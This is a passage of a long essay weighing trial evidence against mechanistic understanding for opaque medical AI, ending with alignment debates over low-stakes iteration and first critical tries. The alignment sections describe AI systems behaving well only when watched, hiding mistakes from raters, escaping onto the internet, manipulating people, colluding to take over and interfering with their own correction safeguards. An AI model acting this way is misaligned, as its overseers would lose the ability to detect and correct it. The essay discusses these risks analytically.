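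The main endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88.

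The trial did not establish a 12% reduction, though many reports described the result that way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The investigators designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion. This is still a useful finding, because the AI group needed far less of the radiologists' time.

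The evidence on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, or about 67 more cancers caught at screening out of every 1,000 cancers. The improvement held across ages and breast densities, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (its specificity), so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. If the figures hold up elsewhere, a health service that rejected the software because nobody could explain its scores would miss cancers it could have found, which is the kind of harm London had in mind.

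The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. This affects how far the trial supports the general case. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds good reason to discourage opaque systems that act on their own, but not to reject every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who did not work on the trial, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and it did not measure long-term outcomes. Interval cancers are a much better endpoint than a count of detections, but they are still a surrogate for what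 women care about most, as extra heartbeats were for the patients in CAST. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women in the AI group will die of breast cancer.

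## The case that trials cannot replace understanding

Few of London's critics think trials are poor evidence. Some argue that a trial alone seldom establishes causation and is a weak guide to what will happen elsewhere. Others think a doctor who cannot give reasons fails the patient even when the answer is right. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries more about the combined effect of thousands of unexplained answers than about any single one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that people have to choose between accuracy and understanding.

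### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that to establish that a treatment causes an outcome, scientists normally need evidence both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. Philosophers call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. It requires a mechanism because chance or bias can also produce a correlation, and so can a third factor that causes both things, which is probably what happened with beta-carotene and lung cancer. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, defend the thesis in its current form and add that the mechanism has to be strong enough to explain the size of the correlation.

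The thesis requires scientists to have evidence that some mechanism exists, but not to know how the treatment works. A very good trial can supply that evidence. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, accept that a large effect in a perfectly randomised, representative and sufficiently large trial would be very strong evidence of a mechanism, because nothing else could explain the result. They say lithium's target in the body "is not known but must exist". Williamson co-wrote the paper, so the thesis is evidently meant to be compatible with prescribing lithium. An AI-designed drug with equally good trials would also meet the requirement.

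The thesis matters more when trials are imperfect, as most are. Homeopathic remedies, for example, are often so dilute that not one molecule of the original substance is left. If a single trial found that such a remedy worked, most scientists would suspect the trial. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 treatments without a plausible mechanism work, that a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time, and that a useless treatment beats the placebo by luck 2.5% of the time. Testing all 1,000 would produce 8 true successes and about 25 false ones, so only about a quarter of the treatments that passed would work. If 300 of 1,000 treatments with a plausible mechanism worked, about 93% of those that passed would be genuine.

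*The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (2022) attributes the disappointing results of trying old drugs against the disease to testing too many hypotheses on the basis of weak mechanistic evidence. An AI planner could make the problem worse by proposing thousands of candidates that nobody can assess in advance. But understanding the mechanism is only one remedy. If investigators ran a second independent trial of every treatment that passed the first, about 91% of those that passed both would work, even in the group where only 10 in 1,000 treatments work. A planner whose earlier proposals had often succeeded would also deserve more initial confidence than one with no record.

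In *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, Greenhalgh (2026) supports a stronger claim by Phyllis Illari and Russo, that investigators rely on beliefs about mechanisms before a trial starts. They need these beliefs to decide whom to enrol, when to treat and what to measure. In the trial that showed folic acid prevents neural tube defects (malformations of the brain and spine), women started taking it before they conceived. The neural tube closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. Greenhalgh points out that if the women had started at their first antenatal visit, the trial would have shown no benefit however many women it enrolled.

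That is a good reason to distrust a negative trial of something nobody understands, but a weaker reason to distrust a positive one. A drug of unknown mechanism that clearly keeps patients alive in a trial has been shown to work, whatever its investigators believed. In most of Greenhalgh's cases, ignorance hides or dilutes a real benefit.

When nobody understands how a drug works, trials can also overstate its benefit. Aronson and colleagues give the example of quetiapine, a schizophrenia drug that regulators later licensed for depression. Its trials used the accepted method of adding up scores for symptoms such as sadness, poor appetite and poor sleep. In the two trials that reported the symptoms separately, sleep improved by far the most. Between 25% and 40% of patients on quetiapine reported drowsiness, against 6% on placebo, and the benefit appeared within a week, sooner than expected.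 Some of the drug's apparent effect on depression may have been sedation. Someone had to think about how the drug acted to notice this, because the total score combined sleep with the other symptoms.

### Howick's reply

Jeremy Howick, who draws the opposite lesson from the CAST trial, thinks that people who want more weight on mechanisms underestimate how easy it is to invent one. He cites bloodletting and the old advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, both of which had a rationale and did harm. The philosopher Miriam Solomon explains that such explanations persuade because a mechanism usually looks complete to the person describing it, even though other mechanisms that nobody has considered may block or reverse it. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reports her example of oestrogen, which did not reduce deaths from heart disease, although doctors expected it to because it would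 lower fats in the blood.

Dalcetrapib, a more recent case, raises HDL cholesterol, the kind that helps clear fat from artery walls. People with more HDL tend to have less heart disease, but a trial of the drug in 15,871 patients found no benefit. Researchers then searched the participants' genes and found that those with one version of a gene had 39% fewer heart attacks and similar events on the drug, while those with another version had 27% more. Aronson and colleagues, writing while a new trial was testing this finding, present dalcetrapib as a case of trials and mechanisms improving each other. In the new trial, reported in 2022, patients with the favourable version did somewhat better on dalcetrapib, but chance could explain the difference. Howick could fairly say that the first mechanism failed and researchers found another.

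He also worries about drug companies' financial motives. A company that can't show that its drug saves lives may still be able to show that the drug acts on the right molecule, and would want regulators to give that evidence more weight. The philosophers Dan Sung and Bennett Holman make a similar point about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved largely on evidence about mechanism. The evidence that it helped patients was weak, and its maker later abandoned the drug.

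Howick's position is more moderate than these examples suggest. In a passage quoted by *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, he accepts that reasoning from mechanisms can provide strong evidence "in certain well-defined cases". Most of his examples also don't count against the thesis as Russo and Williamson state it, because it requires both a mechanism and a trial. Bloodletting had a proposed mechanism but no trial. Aducanumab is a harder case for them. It suggests that once regulators count mechanisms as evidence, they may let a plausible mechanism make up for a poor trial, which the philosophers who want mechanisms considered never intended.

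Jones and colleagues reply that their approach sets a stricter standard, because a treatment needs support from both kinds of study, and the two tend to have different biases. They want reviewers to assess laboratory and modelling studies for bias as strictly as they assess trials, but only some of the tools for this exist. Greenhalgh, who sympathises with the aim, thinks that nothing yet matches the tools for judging trials, and that Howick's warning about "just-so stories" remains largely unanswered. That seems right. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a real mechanism from a good story, and someone who rejects an opaque solution because it has no known mechanism ought to have one.

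### What a trial leaves out

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accept that a trial can show that a treatment worked on the people in it. But they argue that this doesn't show whether it will work elsewhere. To find that out, people need to know why it worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new setting. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (2025) summarises their cautions about the trial itself, which are that chance can still unbalance the groups in any one trial and that an average effect may be of little use when people respond very differently.

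A formula shows why the average can mislead. If a treatment has effect $\Delta_g$ on patients of type $g$, and a share $p_g$ of the trial's patients are of that type, the trial estimates

$$\Delta_{\text{trial}}=\sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g$$

while a hospital where the shares are $q_g$ can expect

$$\Delta_{\text{hospital}}=\sum_g q_g\,\Delta_g.$$

Tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, acts on a receptor that some tumours lack. Suppose it saved 10 lives per 100 patients with the receptor and none among the rest. A trial in which 80% of patients had the receptor would show 8 lives saved per 100. A hospital where half the patients had it could expect 5 per 100, and a patient without it would not benefit. Nobody could work out either of these from the trial result without knowing that the receptor matters.

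This often takes only modest knowledge. Doctors usually set the dose of enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots, by body weight. Aronson and colleagues explain that how fast the body clears it depends more on lean weight than on total weight. The difference was unimportant in the fairly lean patients whom trials often enrol, but dosing an obese patient by total weight risks an overdose. Doctors who know how the body removes enoxaparin can correct the dose, even if they don't know how it stops clots. Opaque AI models are harder to correct in this way, because there may be no list of the hospital features that affect their accuracy.

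### The replies to the lithium comparison

A second group of critics would object to opaque models even if the evidence carried over perfectly. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. They present London's argument about drugs alongside the reply that lithium is a poor comparison.

According to this reply, a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she is prescribing it, even though she doesn't know how it acts on the brain. She knows that her patient has unstable moods, what sort of people took part in the trials and how many of them improved. If her patient belonged to an age group the trials hardly included, she might choose another treatment. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may see a probability of success, but she can't tell which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

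London's defenders could answer that the doctor can look up the trials of whatever treatment the model suggests, so the model has merely reminded her of something she can confirm for herself. That use is unobjectionable, as is using an opaque model for desperate patients who consent and have little to lose. The problem arises when the model recommends a drug for an illness that no trial of the drug has covered. A model would also be most valuable in these cases, because it could find treatments that doctors would never have thought of.

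Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, reach the same conclusion from the patient's side. They argue that when a family doctor doesn't understand a blood test, someone else does. They concede that nobody understands how a drug with no known mechanism works, but say the doctor can still tell the patient about the people in the trials and how investigators tested it. Then they imagine a patient, Mary, to whom a highly accurate model gives a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. In a second version, the model ranks removing both breasts above the hormone treatment she would prefer. When Mary asks why, her doctor can say only that the model is usually right, which they think is too little for her to make an informed choice.

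Part of this contrast disappears once a model has had its own trial. A doctor can tell a woman in Sweden how many women took part in the MASAI trial and how many cancers the AI-supported screening caught. A lithium patient who asks why the drug should work for her will also learn only that it works for many people like her, not whether she will be one of them. Still, everyone in a lithium trial's treatment group took lithium, whereas a model may give every patient different advice. A trial of the model therefore measures the average result of following many recommendations, and Mary's may be unlike any of the others.

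This objection applies to models that choose treatments, but not to drugs that an AI system designed. A doctor would have the same reasons for prescribing such a drug as she has for prescribing lithium.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that proper validation can sometimes be enough to justify relying on an opaque model. But when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, he thinks the doctor has to be able to discuss the reasons, and that this requirement applies to a large class of medical decisions. Blackman and Veerapen are less convinced. They compare unexplained AI answers with idiopathic diagnoses, where doctors name an illness without knowing its cause, and complain that many critics write as if a doctor who uses an AI model must rely on nothing else.

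### Whether doctors will use what they cannot read

Hatherley and colleagues accept much of London's case about drugs. They concede that it is a powerful answer to calls to ban opaque systems, and they mention a study in which citizens' juries cared less about explanations in healthcare than elsewhere. But they dispute his assumption that a more accurate model will make patients healthier, because patients benefit only if doctors respond sensibly to the model's answers, and doctors may not.

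One argument that trials cannot replace understanding rests on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it do better than they do. It is most common among experts, people who have watched the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque. Suppose an opaque model is right 90% of the time, a readable one 87%, and doctors on their own 80%. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque model in half of all cases and the readable one in nine out of ten, and that the cases in which they follow each model are typical. They will then be right 85% of the time with the opaque model and 86.3% with the readable one, so the less accurate model would be better for patients.

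Doctors may also want a program to help them make a diagnosis instead of making it for them. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, so that they could judge those areas themselves. Those pathologists could tolerate some inaccuracy.

A trial can show whether doctors do better with an opaque model or a readable one, provided it tests doctors using the model and measures what happens to patients. London already calls for such trials. When Hatherley and colleagues wrote, they could fairly point to the lack of evidence that accurate systems had improved patients' health. Radiologists in the MASAI trial have since caught more cancers with the help of unexplained scores, so opacity did not stop them from using the software well. Their result doesn't show what would happen in a field where doctors distrust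 the software more, or where its advice is more drastic.

### Designs and plans outside the clinic

Most of the argument about patients does not carry over to a chip or an antenna. Nobody has to agree to an antenna as Mary has to agree to surgery, and engineers who measure its signal don't have to be persuaded to follow advice. Without an explanation, they may later find the design hard to alter because they can't tell which parts matter. That is inconvenient and sometimes very expensive, but it gives them no reason to doubt that the antenna works.

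The argument that people are owed reasons may be stronger for plans than for medical treatments. Under a new electricity market designed by an AI system, some households will pay more, and none of them can refuse it individually as a patient can refuse a treatment. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that accuracy isn't enough when AI systems help to allocate medical resources, because procedural fairness also requires explainability. The same reasoning seems to apply to a plan that allocates costs across a country, since people who lose from a decision can hardly challenge it if nobody can give the reasons for it.

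Hatherley and colleagues' point about users also applies to the officials, who would have to carry out the plan over several years and respond to unexpected events. If they didn't know why a rule was there, they might drop it at the first setback or keep it after conditions had changed.

Jones and colleagues want policymakers, like doctors, to combine comparative studies with evidence about mechanisms. For a single event, there may be no comparison available. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt has argued that a mechanism can sometimes be enough to establish causation in such cases. Her example is the claim that Joe Biden's election caused an emergency immigration rule to continue in 2021, although his election had made its continuation less likely. *Responses to criticisms* (2025) denies that the election was the cause. Whoever is right, an opaque plan carried out for the first time has neither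 comparative nor mechanistic evidence behind it, apart from the planner's record on other problems.

### Intellectual debt

*Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023) reports an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, and that the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve future care. Chemists still can't set out to design a safer version of lithium, for example, because they lack an explanation of how it works.

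In 2019 Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer first and leave the explanation for later. Like financial debt, it can be worth taking on, and medicine has often done so. He thinks that machine learning will let people take on much more of it, in many more fields, and that the debts will compound because unexplained answers affect one another.

Drugs give the clearest example. A trial normally tests one new drug, but among $n$ drugs there are

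$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might interact. A patient who takes 5 drugs has 10 such pairs, and one who takes 10 has 45. The 1,669 approved drugs that Santos and colleagues counted make 1,391,946 pairs. If each pair needed a trial of 3,000 people, the trials would need about 4.2 billion participants, roughly half of everyone alive. There are also some 773 million possible combinations of three drugs. Each new drug adds as many untested pairs as there are drugs already in use, and its own trials may not reveal the dangerous ones. Aronson and colleagues note that investigators may exclude patients who are taking drugs likely to interact with it.

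Understanding how drugs interact reduces the testing needed to find dangerous combinations. The liver breaks down many drugs with a family of enzymes called CYP. If one drug blocks an enzyme that clears another, the second will build up in the body, and pharmacologists can predict this without giving anyone both drugs. Testing 1,669 drugs against ten enzymes each would take 16,690 laboratory tests, compared with 1.4 million trials to test every pair, and the number of tests would grow only in proportion to the number of drugs. Researchers also know that many drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm do so by blocking a particular potassium channel, so they now routinely screen new compounds for that effect.

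London says medicine can do without knowing why a drug works, but preventing drug interactions usually depends on other knowledge. Nobody knows why lithium stops mania, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it, and therefore that some diuretics and common painkillers can raise its level dangerously. Similarly, engineers can often combine a component they cannot explain with others if they know what it takes in, what it puts out and how it affects its surroundings.

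Testing AI systems separately can miss problems that arise when their decisions become each other's inputs. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was sensible against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised both prices by about 27% in every round, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened. Anyone who read both rules could have predicted this. With two opaque models there would be no such rules to read, and testing each model separately would not have revealed the problem.

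Zittrain's argument therefore allows using an opaque solution on its own, as doctors used lithium, but it is a stronger objection to using many of them together. Twenty unexplained models in one hospital would form 190 pairs that might interact, and developers might replace any of the models within a year.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

These disputes would matter less if a readable model could do the same job. When the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, it described an inherent tension between a model's performance and its explainability. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. According to Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that simple models usually perform about as well as deep networks when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful facts, as medical records often do. She adds that people who can read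 a model notice and fix errors in the data, so the readable model may end up more accurate. She would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no readable model could match them.

The evidence favours Rudin for tables of named facts, as Caruana's pneumonia model showed. Images are harder, but Rudin and Joanna Radin cite studies in which researchers built readable steps into image-recognition networks without losing much accuracy. In one of these, the network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts that it learned in training. A user can see which parts the network matched, but not always what it found similar about them, so the network is only partly readable. In 2025, Blackman and Veerapen still listed the loss of performance as an obstacle to explainability, especially for advanced deep learning.

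Later work has also questioned what counts as readable. In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models for two public-policy problems, using tasks such as predicting a model's output. People sometimes understood the supposedly opaque models as well as the simple ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them. A model that an expert can read in principle may still confuse the person who has to use it.

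Rudin's claim is about models that predict or classify, so it gives no reason to expect a readable substitute for a system that designs molecules or draws up plans. People who want an explanation of such a system usually have to get it afterwards, and Babic and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind may give users only a feeling of understanding. A heat map, for instance, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model, but Holm points out that it doesn't show what about those parts mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Hatherley and colleagues add that an account of how a model reached its answer is different from a reason to think the answer is good.

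Holm still thinks it is too early to give up on simplified explanations of AI models. Scientists use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, although it leaves out much about real molecules, and such an explanation of an AI model might be useful in the same way. But scientists trust the gas law because they have tested it and know the pressures and temperatures at which it breaks down. An explanation of an AI model would need similar testing before anyone could rely on it.

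## The view that it depends on whether a failure can be survived

The heart drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial killed patients, but doctors learned from the deaths. Many people who write about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, think this kind of trial and error can substitute for understanding when people can see a failure, the damage is limited, and they can correct the failure before trying again. Otherwise, they don't think a good test record is enough.

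Someone who holds this view can agree with London about a program that reads mammograms and still refuse to let an equally opaque planning program redesign a power grid.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about how a system behaves on average, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do lasting damage before anyone can respond.

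When the stakes are low, individual mistakes do little harm, so developers don't have to foresee every hard case. If the world changes and the system starts making mistakes, they retrain it on the cases it got wrong, and its behaviour improves. This works only if the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from the people retraining it.

Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Suppose an AI system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be how well people can expect things to turn out if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves exactly as intended from then on. If $y_t$ is what the system does and $y_t^*$ is what a well-behaved system would have done, its mistakes cost a total of

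$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right]$$

and developers succeed if they keep this total to roughly $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ or less. Here $\rho$ is the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Because the limit grows with the square root of $T$, the average cost per decision shrinks. If $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 100, the average cost is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million.

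Mathematicians have proved a limit of this kind for a standard training method, but only when the error surface is shaped like a bowl, which isn't the case for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

The formula also shows where the reasoning fails. If one decision can destroy everything people care about, $\rho$ is so large that the limit rules nothing out. If people carry out a plan only once, $T$ is 1 and there are no later decisions to make up for a loss.

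Medicine is low-stakes in this sense for the profession as a whole, but not for each patient. Cade's patient W.B. died, but doctors could learn from his death. The delay $k$ matters as much as the size of each harm, because doctors can keep prescribing a harmful drug until somebody counts the deaths.

Christiano splits the alignment problem into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, and works on the first because he can define it clearly. He does not claim that the real world is low-stakes, and he thinks even a low-stakes world could be dangerous. He imagines one with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. People could still lose control if they couldn't tell what the AI systems were doing, because retraining corrects only the mistakes somebody recognises, and things could get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understood.

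### Goals that nobody can measure in time

For some goals, trial and error doesn't help even when each failure is harmless. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) quotes an example from Christiano. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, she can't find out by experiment soon enough whether she has succeeded. Christiano thinks the campaigner has to understand what she is doing and why it should help.

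Christiano gives other pairs of goals that look alike, though one is easier to pursue by trial and error, such as reducing reported crime and reducing crime, or raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives. People who use trial and error on the harder goal end up pursuing the easier one. Police can cut reported crime by discouraging reports, for example. He expects people to notice such failures and improve the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for anyone to see what has gone wrong.

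The problem of endpoints also arises here. Investigators can correct a bad endpoint when a better one, such as deaths, is easy to count and comes soon enough. If they judge a social policy by reported satisfaction, they have no count of good lives to replace it with. An AI-designed drug therefore does much better by Christiano's test than an AI-designed social policy, even if people understand both equally poorly.

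### How people can miss a problem

Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, begins with how most engineers work: they try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks that if this works for advanced AI, people will probably survive, so researchers who want to improve the odds should study the cases where it fails. This is an argument about where to spend effort, and it doesn't show how likely those cases are.

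He mentions two well-known ways it could fail, a sudden jump in AI abilities and an AI system that behaves well only because people are watching, but he is more interested in ordinary ways that need neither. In one, people give somebody a reason to hide problems. For example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also stop the software from reporting others, so customers still run into those bugs and the executive no longer hears about them.

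Wentworth thinks developers do the same thing to AI systems when they train them on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People score the system's answers, and training makes highly scored answers more common. Training doesn't discourage the kinds of mistakes that raters reliably miss, and may encourage them. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. He admits that real organisations hide problems all the time without killing everyone, but thinks this is only because people have not had the power to cause a disaster on that scale.

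His objection applies most to endpoints that depend on someone's judgement. Deaths are harder to hide than mistakes in an answer, provided investigators chose to count them. Much of the incentive to hide problems goes away if investigators measure outcomes independently of the people and systems that benefit from a good result.

Another of Wentworth's cases involves a solution that passes every test. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its designer publishes the plans. But nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and because it can, anyone can now build a bomb.

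Drug trials partly guard against this mistake, because investigators record any illness a patient has, not just the ones they expected. But a trial wouldn't reveal that somebody could misuse a drug, because that possibility doesn't make any patient ill. A physicist who understood the generator would probably have thought of the bomb without running any test, so understanding helps here because people who have it know what to ask.

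Perhaps an AI system could suggest the missing question. Wentworth replies with a story about a medieval lord fighting an enemy with better technology. The enemy runs water through a heap of manure and mixes the result with coal and sulphur. One AI adviser tells the lord the powder will explode. Another says the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and if he tests the recipe himself, he will be making explosives on the advice of a machine he has no reason to trust.

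The lord is not quite as helpless as Wentworth suggests. He could have someone light a spoonful of the powder from a distance, much as investigators start phase 1 with a small dose. The story better illustrates dangers that don't show up at a small scale, and Wentworth gives a historical example of one.

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of an engine would have shown nothing wrong. The damage to people's minds took years to appear. Wentworth says that a test would have had to run for decades on a large population, which is in effect how leaded petrol was used. Post-marketing surveillance would not have helped much either. Doctors report liver failure, but nobody reports a slight loss of intelligence, and almost everybody breathed the exhaust, so there was hardly anyone unexposed to compare them with.

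Leaded petrol is a less clear case of missing knowledge than Wentworth implies, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. Someone who reasoned from how lead acts on the body had grounds to worry before any large study existed. The case is therefore a fairly good example for critics who say that trials can't replace understanding.

The last difficulty Wentworth raises is choosing whom to trust. People who are not programmers can't easily tell a good programmer from a bad one. They can check whether the program runs, but they may not know what else to check. Hiring an expert to choose the expert has the same problem, so people can't reliably improve their choice of advisers by trial and error.

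Trials help least where results are slow or ambiguous. A trial can settle a dispute between cardiologists about a drug without anyone having to judge which cardiologist is wiser. But if an AI planner advises on twenty-year projects, nobody will have a trial result when they need one.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI system intelligent enough to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure at that level to learn from it.

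Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, so he doesn't say the problem is unsolvable. But people tend to discover simple, sturdy solutions late. For decades, for example, most neural networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky expects people to be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

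Yudkowsky thinks a critical try can happen without anybody approving a plan, for example by running a system that could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to do dangerous work, or that could manipulate the people it talks to. If he is right, testing a powerful enough planner could itself be dangerous, even if everyone intended to reject its plans.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal by building small models of alignment failures, testing ways to fix them, and studying deception in AI systems too weak to do much harm. He also expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so the first system able to overpower people would come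 after slightly less capable ones.

Christiano does see a serious problem in that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may keep going until it is too late. In most fields, failures eventually force people to admit a mistake, but he thinks that with AI people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for the largest questions. He says this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

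On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky also thinks people couldn't verify a decisive plan proposed by an AI system, such as a new method for aligning other systems. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. This is true of most drugs and chips, because people can measure them. Wentworth's lord is an exception, because he can't easily check even a true warning.

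Yudkowsky restated his case in May 2026, complaining that people kept misreading it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he says that learning from earlier systems helps, but that people won't learn enough. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) He relies mostly on historical comparisons.

NASA engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth, so that they could repair faults after launch. In November 1982 an update meant to look after its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive any update, including one to undo the mistake. NASA lost Mars Observer eleven months into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in zero gravity during the flight, and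 exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the probe on Earth, but not for eleven months in zero gravity.

France spent years fortifying its borders in the 1930s, using what it had learned in the First World War. French planners expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week. In 1940 the Germans came through it, and France fell. Yudkowsky argues that the French had many chances to learn from small battles but could not fight the whole war again.

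He argues that AI developers face the same kind of gap, because they can safely experiment only on systems that can't kill everyone. A system that can kill everyone differs in that respect from the ones they could safely test, and may know this. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars.

These comparisons show that knowledge gained in safe conditions can fail under real ones, but not how often it does. Viking 1 landed and worked for six years, so a project without repairs can succeed, and Yudkowsky accepts this. He says such projects succeed because engineers attempt only those that established science suggests will work, and he doesn't think superintelligence is one of them. The loss of Mars Observer is also a problem for anyone who wants explanations to replace trials, because its engineers knew the relevant physics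 almost perfectly.

Readers replying to *Irretrievability* objected that the dispute is one of degree. Both sides agree that there is a critical try and that people can learn something before it, so the question is how much of what they learn will still be true on that try. The historical cases don't show how much that will be for AI. Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt at the invasion and succeeded.

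A third reader described all of Yudkowsky's cases as a race between how fast something goes wrong and how fast people can correct it. With Viking, people lost all ability to make corrections. With Mars Observer, they didn't see the problem growing. France misjudged both speeds. This view is close to Christiano's definition of low stakes, in which people can retrain a system faster than it can do serious harm. It also means that one institution can survive a hazard that a slower-reacting one can't.

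### What makes a try critical

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to separate the parts of Yudkowsky's claim. He notes that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they could not learn from a fatal poisoning. They are right not to worry, because poison is so unlikely. Having one chance is frightening only when failure is also reasonably probable.

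People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers achieved by working first in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks the real worry is that people can't do this with AI, because a test with nothing at stake may be too unlike the real case. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to make a system turn down a chance to do catastrophic harm, but they can't safely offer it that chance to see what it does.

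Carlsmith then asks whether there must be a critical try at all. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A single system might have this ability, but if power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, no single system ever would. He thinks people should aim for that.

Avoiding it is harder when several AI systems could act together. For example, people might need a superintelligent defender to guard against a superintelligent hacker, and the two could take over if they cooperated. Stopping the systems from communicating might prevent this, but it would not help if many systems each sought power at about the same time for their own reasons, perhaps because a war had made everyone vulnerable. If they acted months apart, people would have time to deal with each one before the next.

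On this account, whether a failure is survivable depends partly on choices people make before they test anything. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposes a strategy based on this idea. Developers of early advanced AI systems would give priority to safeguards that let them catch and fix a misaligned model, even after releasing it. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Yudkowsky would answer with the example of Viking 1, whose engineers had built a way to correct mistakes and then broke it by mistake. An AI system might also interfere with the safeguards meant to correct it.

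### A case for careful iteration

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), a partial reply to Wentworth, Max Harms thinks that trying to build a superintelligence by trial and error would be reckless and would probably fail. But he doubts that anyone can know that it would fail.

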